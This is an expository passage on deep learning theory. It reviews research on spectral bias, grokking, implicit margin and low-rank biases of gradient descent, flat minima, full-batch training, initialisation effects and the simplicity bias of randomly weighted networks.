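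*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proved a similar result for very wide networks. The directions come from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the prediction on another. Each direction converges at a rate set by its eigenvalue. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the smoothest functions have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

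### From smooth functions to complicated ones

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50, sampled at 200 points. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the high-frequency waves were up to ten times as strong. They named this spectral bias. A possible reason is that a ReLU network needs large weights to produce rapid changes, and gradient descent increases weights only gradually.

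They also added waves of different frequencies to the labels of MNIST digits. With high-frequency noise, the validation loss dipped early in training and then rose as the network began to fit the noise. Making this noise stronger barely affected the best validation loss. Low-frequency noise did much more harm, because the network fitted it from the start. The network therefore learns simpler patterns first, whether or not they are true, and this order protects against noise only if the noise is more complicated than the signal.

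Frequency is hard to define for photographs, so *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) uses network depth as a measure of complexity. It compares a deep convolutional network during training with shallower networks already trained on the same CIFAR-10 task, and measures how much of the deep network's information about the labels each shallower network accounts for. The results support the conjecture that a simpler model accounts for nearly all of this information at first, and for a fixed amount once the deep network has learned more than the simpler model. That amount stayed the same during overfitting, so the network kept the simple function when it began to memorise. The paper does not settle on a general measure of complexity, which may depend on the data, the architecture and the starting weights.

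Some complicated functions are easier to learn because they contain simpler parts. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define a function's "leap" as the largest number of new inputs a network must learn to use at once. If the inputs are random signs, the product $x_1x_2x_3$ has a leap of 3, because no smaller group of inputs gives any information about it. The sum $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ has a leap of 1, because the network can learn to use the inputs one at a time. They conjecture that learning takes about $d^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)}$ steps with $d$ inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs, that is on the order of a million steps for the product and 10,000 for the sum. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks, under technical assumptions about how SGD runs.

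### Separate timescales for learning and overfitting

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, worked out how long the delay before overfitting lasts. Their network has $m$ hidden units and computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i, x\rangle),$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The inputs have $d$ independent components, and the label depends on a single direction among them, plus noise. The number of examples is $n = \alpha m d$, with $\alpha$ held constant.

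The delay comes from the output weights $a_i$. By a theorem of Bartlett's, the network's ability to fit noise is at most proportional to the average size of these weights times $\sqrt{d/n}$, which here equals $1/\sqrt{\alpha m}$. Fitting the noise therefore requires weights of order $\sqrt m$, but learning the true direction does not. If the weights start small, training goes through three phases:

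- At times of order 1, the network finds the true direction, and training and test error fall together.
- Between 1 and $m$, the output weights grow while the test error stays roughly constant.
- From about $m$ onwards, the training error drops to zero and the test error rises. The hidden units turn away from the true direction, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning".

If the output weights are already of order $\sqrt m$ at the start, the network can skip most of the first phase and fit the noise, and it predicts worse.

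Wider networks overfit *later* in this model, contrary to the classical expectation. But since $\alpha$ is fixed, doubling the width also doubles the number of examples, so the result doesn't show what happens when only the network grows. Most of the calculation uses a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, which agreed well with simulations of real two-layer networks. What Montanari and Urbani proved is weaker: the generalisation gap is at most of order $t^2/\sqrt m$, so overfitting cannot begin before a time of order $m^{1/4}$. (Diffusion models, which generate images, show a similar pair of timescales.)

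### Grokking

In some tasks, networks memorise before they learn the pattern. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Modulo 97, 90 + 10 is 3. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network had no information about the number's size or neighbours.

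A network trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations for division modulo 97 fitted its training set in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other equations, the validation set, stayed close to chance until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only towards a million. Power and his co-authors called this delayed generalisation grokking. They think it is distinct from double descent because validation accuracy never fell before it rose, and the improvement could come tens of thousands of epochs after the training loss became very small.

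The delay before generalisation depended strongly on the amount of data. When the task was to combine permutations of five objects and the training set held 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the table from the training set increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Removing five points would therefore multiply the number of steps by roughly five to eight. The time needed to fit the training set hardly changed. With larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rose more or less together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most other interventions. On one polynomial, the network did not generalise in the available time, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

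### How a network adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes after it has generalised. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of all pairs. It places the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face with 113 hours, and adds by rotating. For a frequency $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, it represents $a$ by $\cos(w_ka)$ and $\sin(w_ka)$, does the same for $b$, and combines them with the identity

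$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) - \sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

and the matching one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score made up of terms

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

which reach their maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. With one frequency, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, which is hardly a difference. This network uses five, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is nearly right on one circle is usually far off on another, so the right answer stands out in the total.

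Terms of this form explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, and removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

Knowing the algorithm allowed Nanda and his co-authors to look for it earlier in training. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies kept, and the training loss with those five removed. The first shows how well the algorithm works by itself, and the second how much the network can do by memorising. Three phases emerged:

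- Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised and made no use of the algorithm.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, the algorithm gradually took over on the training examples, while the test loss stayed flat.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution, and the test loss suddenly dropped.

The jump in test accuracy therefore came after thousands of epochs of steady progress. But computing these measures requires knowing the final algorithm, so nobody could have used them to predict the jump.

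The algorithm may also explain why memorisation comes first here. Photographs of cats resemble each other before any training, but the symbols for 5 and 6 have nothing in common until the network has arranged the numbers on a circle. Song and Ye cite a demonstration by Pearce and co-workers in which a network that starts with the numbers already on a circle generalises immediately.

Later work has extended the analysis to other operations. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a network trained on modular multiplication uses logarithms to turn it into addition. For example, modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is the second power and 6 is the third. To multiply 2 by 6, add the exponents to get the fifth power, which is 5. This is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural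 Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that networks trained with different settings learn different mechanisms for the same addition task.

### Circuit efficiency

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) asked why a network that already fits its data should keep changing. They use "circuit" to mean a mechanism inside the network that maps inputs to output scores. Once the network gets every training answer right, it can still lower its loss by raising the scores of the correct answers. This takes larger weights, but weight decay pushes weights to be smaller. A circuit that produces the same scores with smaller weights is more efficient, and training gradually strengthens it and weakens less efficient ones. In their account, grokking requires a circuit that generalises, is more efficient than the memorising circuit, and takes longer to learn.

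Memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because the network must store each new example, whereas a general rule covers new examples without larger weights. Suppose memorising takes one unit of squared weight per example and the rule takes 1,000 units in total. The rule is then more efficient once the dataset exceeds 1,000 examples. Varma and his co-authors call this crossover the critical dataset size, and they used it to predict behaviour that nobody had reported.

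One prediction, called "ungrokking", was that a network that has generalised should return to memorising if it continues training on a dataset below the critical size. This happened even though the smaller dataset contained only examples the network had already seen. Test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero over a narrow range of dataset sizes, and this range did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, as the theory also predicts.

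Varma and colleagues thought the two circuits might coexist near the critical size and give middling accuracy, which they called "semi-grokking". At least 6 of 200 training runs clearly showed this, including one that ended at 83% accuracy. This is weaker evidence, because the theory allowed for semi-grokking but didn't require it, and they suspect that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training.

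The main difficulty is that the theory depends on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without weight decay or some other regulariser, but the million-step run by Power and colleagues used none. Varma and colleagues reply that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, but more slowly than weight decay does.

### Grokking without weight decay

Other researchers explain the delay by the speed of learning alone. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes work by Kumar and colleagues in which a network first fits the data with nearly fixed internal features, much like a linear model, and only later learns features that suit the task. They produced this form of grokking with plain gradient descent.

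Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, reduced the idea to a model they could solve. One feature always has the value $\varepsilon$ times the label $y = \pm1$, so it determines the label, but it is very small. Another $d$ features are pure noise. The model's output is

$$f(x) = uv\,x_1 + \langle w, z\rangle,$$

where $x_1$ is the true feature and $z$ holds the noise features. The noise weights $w$ quickly fit most of the training labels by chance correlations. The contribution of the true feature, $\theta = \varepsilon uv$, then grows according to

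$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 2\varepsilon q\,(1-\theta)\,\theta - 2\lambda\theta,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $q$, roughly $1 - d/n$, is the share of the labels' variation that the noise features cannot fit. Growth is slow because $\varepsilon$ is small, and because $\theta$ starts near zero and grows in proportion to itself.

The model generalises late even without weight decay ($\lambda = 0$), and too much weight decay prevents it from generalising at all, because $\theta$ can grow only if $\lambda < \varepsilon q$. With 400 examples, 360 noise features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is about 0.001, and in the experiment a weight decay of 0.001 stopped the model from learning the true feature. If there are more noise features than examples and the signal is very weak, the noise features fit all the training examples and leave no error from which the model could learn the true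 feature, so test accuracy stays at 50%.

Whether a network memorises first can also depend on its size. Song and Ye trained transformers of many sizes on modular division and compared how long each took to generalise with how long it took to memorise an equal amount of random data. They estimated that a network needs about 55,000 parameters to store the training set for division modulo 113. Some larger networks still generalised without delay, because memorising would have taken them longer. Larger networks do both faster, but memorising speeds up more, so beyond a certain size networks memorise first and grokking appears.

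Across ten moduli, the network size at which the two times crossed was closely related to the size at which grokking began, although grokking typically began in networks about a third smaller than predicted. The fitted curves also implied that no network would grok consistently for moduli above about 168. There were five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199.

Grokking seems to be much milder outside such tasks. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it for handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weak and the training set-up was unusual. Researchers have not agreed on a theory of grokking, although *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that it occurs in ridge regression.

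### After the training error reaches zero

The order of learning explains why early stopping works, but not why a network trained to zero error still generalises. The two-direction example ends at $w = (1, 5)$ whichever weight converges first, so a separate step size for each direction could reverse the order without changing the final predictions. Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted every label in CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, and stopping early did not help. In grokking, stopping early would have prevented generalisation.

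The order in which a network learns could still affect the result when many solutions fit the data. A network that has already learned the main pattern has only the exceptions left to store, and it may be able to store them without disturbing the rest. Networks have been found to keep their simple functions during overfitting, which is consistent with this but does not explain why they keep them. Varma et al. offer a reason why a network would prefer a general rule after fitting everything, but it relies on weight decay, and image networks generalise without that. Arpit et al. concluded that, since networks can fit noise, "it is unclear why they find generalizable solutions on real data".

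## Does gradient descent steer networks towards solutions that generalise?

Many researchers think that networks generalise because gradient descent tends to reach simple solutions among the many that fit the training data. It does so in linear regression, where gradient descent started from zero finds the minimum-norm solution. But deep networks are not linear in their weights, and classifiers are usually trained with a loss other than squared error, so this result doesn't directly apply to them.

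### The widest margin

Most classifiers are trained to minimise the logistic loss or, for more than two classes, its generalisation, cross-entropy. If the label is $y = \pm 1$ and the model's output is $f$, the logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-yf})$, which approaches zero as $yf$ grows but never reaches it. Once a linear classifier with output $\langle w, x\rangle$ classifies every training example correctly, doubling $w$ lowers the loss without changing any of its decisions. Training therefore makes the weights grow without limit, and the predicted classes depend only on the direction of $w$.

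Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out this direction. They assume that some linear classifier separates the training data and that the step size is small enough. Then, from any starting point, the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector with $y_i\langle \hat w, x_i\rangle \ge 1$ for every example, and $\rho(t)$ grows at most like $\log\log t$. The boundary that belongs to $\hat w$ has the widest margin, meaning the greatest possible distance to the nearest training example. It is the boundary that a support vector machine would choose, although the loss contains no term for the margin.

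The reason is the exponential in the loss. Each step adds a multiple of every training example to the weights, and the multiplier is about $e^{-yf}$ once the outputs are large. If two positive examples have outputs of 5 and 10, the first has a multiplier about 150 times larger. When the weights have doubled, the outputs are 10 and 20 and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary still influence its direction.

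Convergence to the widest-margin direction is very slow. The training loss falls like $1/t$, but for almost all datasets the distance from that direction falls only like $1/\log t$, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and his co-authors suggest that this slow convergence is why classifiers can keep improving long after the training error reaches zero.

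*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that standard bounds guarantee a low error on new data for classifiers with a wide margin. But the theorem also holds for random labels, if a linear classifier can separate them. Gradient descent then still finds the widest margin available, but that margin will typically be narrow. Its bias towards wide margins is therefore useful only when the data allow one.

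Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to networks whose output is multiplied by $c^L$ when all the weights are multiplied by $c$. ReLU networks with $L$ layers have this property if their units have no thresholds. The margin, adjusted for the size of the weights $\theta$, is

$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \min_i \frac{y_i f_\theta(x_i)}{\lVert\theta\rVert^L}.$$

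Lyu and Li proved that once the loss is low enough to guarantee zero training error, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. They also proved that any direction in which the weights settle satisfies the first-order conditions for the widest margin (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions). This is weaker than the linear result, because a solution can satisfy those conditions even if its margin is far from the widest. For ReLU networks, the proof also assumes infinitely small steps. In experiments on MNIST, the margin kept growing slowly after the network had fitted the data.

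Other optimisers widen margins that are measured differently. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) proves a similar theorem for a family of steepest-descent methods, each with its own norm for measuring the size of the weights. Madhow and Wang point out that networks generalise with many combinations of optimiser and loss, and question whether theorems about particular combinations can be the main explanation.

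### Low rank

Gradient descent shows a different preference in matrix completion, the task of filling in a table from some of its entries, such as viewers' ratings of films. The usual assumption is that the table has low rank. In a table of rank 1 every row is a multiple of the same row, and a table of rank 5 combines five such patterns. Take the table

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & x \end{pmatrix}.$$

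Any $x$ fits the three known entries. One rule is to choose the lowest rank, which is 1 here. The second row must then be twice the first, so $x = 4$. Another common rule is to choose the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which measure the strength of the table's independent patterns. At $x = 4$ the singular values are 5 and 0, which sum to 5. At $x = 1$ they are 3 and 1, which sum to 4, the smallest possible total. The two rules give different answers here, but the same answer when the true table has low rank and enough entries are known.

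Writing the table as a product $W_2W_1$ and training both matrices by gradient descent turns this into a problem about networks. The product is a two-layer network without nonlinearity, and the matrices are large enough to produce a table of any rank. Gunasekar and co-workers found in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) that training still led to tables with a low nuclear norm. They conjectured that it would find the table with the lowest norm if the steps were small enough and the weights started close enough to zero.

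Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, used products of $N$ matrices and showed that each singular value $\sigma$ changes at a rate proportional to

$$\sigma^{2 - 2/N}.$$

Suppose two singular values are currently 0.1 and 0.001, and the data pull equally hard on both. With two matrices the larger one grows 100 times as fast, and with three matrices about 460 times as fast. Strong patterns therefore grow first, and weak ones may still be close to zero when the table fits the known entries. When few entries were known in 100 by 100 tables with a true rank of 5 or 10, products of three or four matrices recovered the missing entries much better than products of two. In these cases the solutions had a lower effective rank than the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which counts against the conjecture.

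The effect depends on the size of the starting weights. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) stresses that small starting weights are particularly important for reaching low rank, and that large enough weights can lead to "lazy" training, in which a network behaves almost like a linear model.

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved that no norm can describe what gradient descent minimises here. Their argument applies to the table above if we change the 1 to 0. The determinant of the completed table is then $0 \cdot x - 2 \cdot 2 = -4$, whatever $x$ is. But with very small steps and suitably balanced starting weights, the determinant of the product cannot change sign during training, and for common random starting weights it is positive half the time. If it starts positive,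 the product can approach the known entries but never match them exactly. When the top-left entry is 0.01 and the other two are close to 2, a positive determinant requires $0.01x$ to be above about 4, so $x$ has to be above about 400. As the loss goes to zero, $x$ and every norm of the table go to infinity, while the table gets ever closer to rank 1.

Razin and Cohen propose that gradient descent minimises rank. They observed the same tendency in tensor factorisation, which factorises tables with more than two dimensions and corresponds to a type of nonlinear network. Nobody has yet shown that any notion of rank explains why an ordinary image classifier generalises.

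### Flat minima

None of these results depend on randomness, since they hold when every step uses all the training data. An older argument is that networks generalise because of the noise in SGD, which comes from estimating each step from a small batch.

The loss forms a landscape over the weights. It stays low over a wide area around a flat minimum and rises steeply around a sharp one. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that flat minima generalise better. A flat minimum takes fewer digits per weight to specify, and models with short descriptions tend to overfit less. New data also shift the minimum slightly, which raises the loss less if the minimum is flat. If the loss is $\tfrac12 h(w - w^*)^2$ and the minimum shifts by 0.1, the loss at the old minimum rises by 0.005 if it is flat, with $h = 1$, but by 0.5 if it is sharp, with $h = 100$.

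Noise should favour flat minima because a random push large enough to throw the weights out of a narrow valley will not get them out of a wide one. Large steps have a similar effect even without noise. As in linear regression, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta h$, so the distance grows if $\eta h > 2$. With a step size of 0.1, training cannot settle in a valley with $h$ above 20.

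Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, tested this on six networks. They trained each with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the training set, which have much less noise. Their measure of sharpness is the largest increase in the loss within a small box around the solution, as a percentage of one plus the loss. Three of the networks gave these results:

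| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batches (%) | Test accuracy, large batches (%) | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03 | 97.81 | 1.2 | 205 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24 | 87.26 | 8.7 | 925 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08 | 57.81 | 12.8 | 422 |

In Keskar and colleagues' experiments, large batches led to sharper minima and lower test accuracy on all six networks, although both batch sizes fitted the training data well. But the increase in sharpness was a poor predictor of the loss in accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose by a factor of about 170 and accuracy hardly changed, while on CIFAR-100, sharpness rose by a factor of 33 and accuracy fell by five points. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, also reports that sharpness differed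 by a factor of 11.8 when accuracy differed by only 1.61 points. When Keskar and colleagues added data augmentation and other remedies to large-batch training, the accuracy gap narrowed although the minima stayed relatively sharp.

Large batches mean fewer updates per pass through the data. Hoffer and co-workers argued in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) that this was the real cause of the gap in generalisation between large and small batches. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, reports that the gap disappeared once the number of updates was adjusted. It also cites ImageNet training that used batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy, by taking larger steps and building up to them gradually.

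### The trouble with measuring sharpness

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that sharpness can change while the network's predictions stay the same. If we multiply the weights into a ReLU unit by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10, the network computes the same function. Suppose a single unit has output $w_2\max(w_1x, 0)$ and there is one training example, $x = 1$ with label 1. The weights $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both fit it. Adding 0.1 to $w_2$ changes the output to 1.1 in the first case, where half the squared error becomes 0.005, and to 2 in the second, where it becomes 0.5. Rescaling like this can make almost any minimum as sharp as we like, by the usual measures of curvature, without affecting how the network generalises.

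This rules out a general law that networks at sharp minima predict badly. Sharpness could still be informative when we compare networks trained in similar ways, because the minima SGD finds in practice may differ by more than such rescaling. One way to correct for rescaling is to measure sharpness relative to the size of each weight. In the example, increasing $w_2$ by 10% changes the output to 1.1 in both cases.

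Even corrected measures of sharpness predict generalisation inconsistently. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tests several of them on convolutional networks and transformers, including both networks trained from scratch and fine-tuned ones. In multiple cases, sharper networks did better on data from a different source than the training set.

Foret and co-workers took a more direct approach in 2021 with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to have a low loss throughout a small neighbourhood of its weights:

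$$\min_w \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon).$$

At each step, sharpness-aware minimisation moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Foret's group presented it as an efficient way to improve generalisation. Its success is some evidence that looking for flat regions helps, but the method also changes training in other ways, so flatness may not be the reason it works.

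### Training without noise

If the noise in SGD were essential, networks trained without it should generalise badly. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and computed every step from all 50,000 training images. The network generalised poorly with the settings that suit SGD, so they changed the procedure in stages. In the table, each row from the third onwards adds to the procedure in the row above.

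| Training procedure | Updates | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, same number of passes | 300 | 75.42 |
| Ten times as many passes, gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| Limit on the length of each gradient | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| Penalty on gradients, higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68 |

The penalty comes from an analysis of SGD with a step size $\tau$ that is small but not infinitely so. On average, SGD then behaves approximately as if it were minimising not the loss $L$ but

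$$L(\theta) + \frac{\tau}{4|\mathcal B|}\sum_{B \in \mathcal B}\lVert\nabla L_B(\theta)\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal B$ is the set of batches and $L_B$ is the loss on batch $B$. The extra term favours weights at which the gradient is small on every batch separately, and not only on average. Geiping and his co-authors added it explicitly, using fixed blocks of 32 pictures. When they added the same kind of penalty to ordinary SGD, accuracy hardly changed (95.81%), as one would expect if SGD already had this preference. Simply adding random noise to the full gradient did not close the gap, and sharpness-aware minimisation brought no significant gain.

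These runs still used random data augmentation. To remove that randomness as well, Geiping's group made ten altered copies of each picture in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training on this larger dataset reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same pictures.

Randomness in the updates is therefore not necessary for good generalisation, at least on this task. The optimiser may still have a useful bias, because the final penalty imitates one that SGD has. But this bias seems to add only about two points of accuracy. Full-batch training reached 93.85% without the penalty, and most of the earlier shortfall came from unstable training and too few updates.

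### Starting from a bad solution

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, tested whether SGD would find a good solution from an unfavourable starting point. They made several copies of each training picture, blanked out some pixels at random, gave every copy a random label, and trained a network until it fitted them all. They then continued training on the original pictures with the true labels. Plain SGD, without momentum, weight decay or data augmentation, reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 from both this start and ordinary random weights. With an 18-layer ResNet, test accuracy was 56.0% from the bad start and 84.8% from random weights.

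SGD changed the weights only as much as was needed to fit the new labels. From the bad start, they moved by about a fifth of their final size, compared with 95% from ordinary random weights. This is compatible with the margin theorem for networks, which does not guarantee the widest margin and applies only in the limit of infinite training.

Liu and his co-authors then added the usual techniques to the second stage of training:

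| Added to plain SGD | Test accuracy, ordinary start (%) | Test accuracy, bad start (%) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| all three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

They conclude that explicit regularisation contributes more to generalisation than SGD's own bias does. Weight decay and augmentation fit this reading, because they penalise a complicated network even while it is far from any good solution. Momentum fits less well. It carries part of each step into the next and penalises nothing, yet it repaired almost all of the damage by itself. With their setting of 0.9, repeated steps in the same direction grow to ten times their normal size, so larger effective steps may have allowed SGD to leave the bad region.

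### How long a network remembers its start

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, studied the effect of the starting point without any random labels. They multiplied the random starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and measured the spread in test accuracy. A nine-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 by SGD, with a deliberately low learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, reached at least 99.5% training accuracy for every factor. Its test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 barely changed this spread of about 26 points.

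Other procedures largely erased the difference. The spread was 4.3 points with Adam, 8.1 with SGD at a learning rate of 0.1, and 0.3 with a learning rate of 0.01 and strong weight decay. Under a standard recipe with large steps, momentum, weight decay and augmentation, the spread was zero and accuracy was 94.2%, the highest in the study.

The single unit from the rescaling example shows why the final weights depend on the initial ones when steps are small. When the steps are infinitely small, $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ stays constant during training. Weights that start at $(0.1, 0)$ end close to $(1, 1)$, but weights that start at $(3, 0)$ end near $(3.02, 0.33)$, however long training lasts. Weight decay shrinks this difference of squares by a factor of $e^{-2\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is its strength and $t$ is the training time. Finite random steps also shrink it, but much more slowly.

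Das and her co-authors therefore measure training by its accumulated regularisation. For step sizes $\eta_k$ and batch size $b$, the relevant totals are

$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_k \eta_k^2 \quad\text{for the noise in SGD}, \qquad \lambda\sum_k \eta_k \quad\text{for weight decay}.$$

In the low-rate runs, the noise total was only 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000, which fits the finding that longer training made no difference. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128, a weight-decay total of 0.94 left a spread of 17.4 points, while a total of 4.7 reduced the spread to less than one point. The formulas come from linear models, and the experiments cover one dataset and one family of networks, so the exact thresholds may not hold elsewhere.

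Even the worst networks in these experiments generalised considerably. Liu's bad solutions on CIFAR-10 classified 56% of the test pictures correctly, and Das's low-rate networks at least 58.6%, where guessing would give 10%. Das and colleagues cite Mingard and co-workers, who distinguish between why overparameterised networks generalise at all and how to improve a network that already does. The choice of optimiser and starting point changed test accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points, which matters a great deal in practice, but no network trained on true labels came close to chance.

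## Would almost any network that fits the data generalise?

If even badly trained networks do much better than chance, generalisation may not depend much on the optimiser. A rival explanation, sometimes called the volume hypothesis, is that most of the weight settings that fit the training data also predict well on new data. Any search that favours no part of the weight space would then usually find a good solution. Neyshabur and colleagues assumed the opposite in 2014.

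### From parameters to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, start from what they call the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of the parameters $\theta$ to the function $f_\theta$ that the network computes. Many settings give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others, so sampling parameters uniformly does not sample functions uniformly.

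A single unit is enough to show this. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$ and 0 otherwise. If each of the three parameters can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. With 12 of them the output is always 0, and with 4 it is always 1. The other 11 settings give 11 different functions, such as "both inputs are 1". A random setting therefore computes one of the two constant functions 59% of the time.

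*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) uses strings of bits that describe functions to explain why random weights are more likely to produce simple functions. Suppose every string has 1,000 bits, but a computer reads it only up to the first "end" marker. A function whose description takes 20 bits, marker included, leaves the other 980 free, so a random string describes it with a probability of at least $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. A function whose only description takes 500 bits has a probability of $2^{-500}$. Making all the strings longer would not change either number. If extra weights in a network work like the unread bits, making the network larger need not make complicated functions more likely.

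To see whether they do, Valle Pérez and his co-authors studied a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs. It has 128 possible inputs and can compute almost all of the $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) possible functions. They drew its weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. The $r$-th most frequent function had a probability of about

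$$\frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

The most frequent function came up about once in 89 draws, while the average probability of a function is $3 \times 10^{-39}$. All the frequent functions were simple, meaning that a standard compression method (Lempel–Ziv) could greatly shorten each function's list of 128 outputs. The choice between a normal and a uniform distribution for the weights made little difference.

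This pattern agrees with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ approximates the length of the shortest description of $f$, and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on $f$. The bound does not prove that networks are biased. It implies only that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones must be simple, so the case for a bias in networks rests on experiments.

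Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar bias in a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The more probable a labelling was, the fewer pictures lay close to a decision boundary. They also estimated the probability that a random network would produce all the labels of a given training set. It fell by many orders of magnitude as they corrupted more of the labels. This probability therefore distinguishes true labels from random ones, as Zhang and colleagues required of an explanation. Weights that memorise random labels fill a far smaller part of weight space than weights that fit the true labels.

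### How strong the bias has to be

Each complicated function is improbable, but there are many more complicated functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-aK}$, their total probability is proportional to $2^{(1-a)K}$. At $a = 1$ the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity is equally likely. At $a = 0.8$, a function of complexity 100 is about a trillion times less likely than one of complexity 50, but all the functions of complexity 100 together are about a thousand times more likely than all those of complexity 50.

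Mingard, Rees and colleagues (*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, 2025) tested whether the bias towards simple functions matters by weakening it. They used a ten-layer network with S-shaped units on the same 128 inputs, and raised the standard deviation of its random weights from 1 to 8. At 1, the network was about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. At 8, it usually computed a complicated one, although each of the simplest functions was still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. They then trained both versions until they made no errors on 64 of the inputs, and tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, the version with the weaker bias did much worse, so training did not make up for the weaker bias. Both versions did badly on very complicated targets.

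This is better evidence than a correlation, because Mingard and colleagues changed the bias themselves. But Das and colleagues found that larger starting weights also change the course of training, so part of the difference may come from the optimiser.

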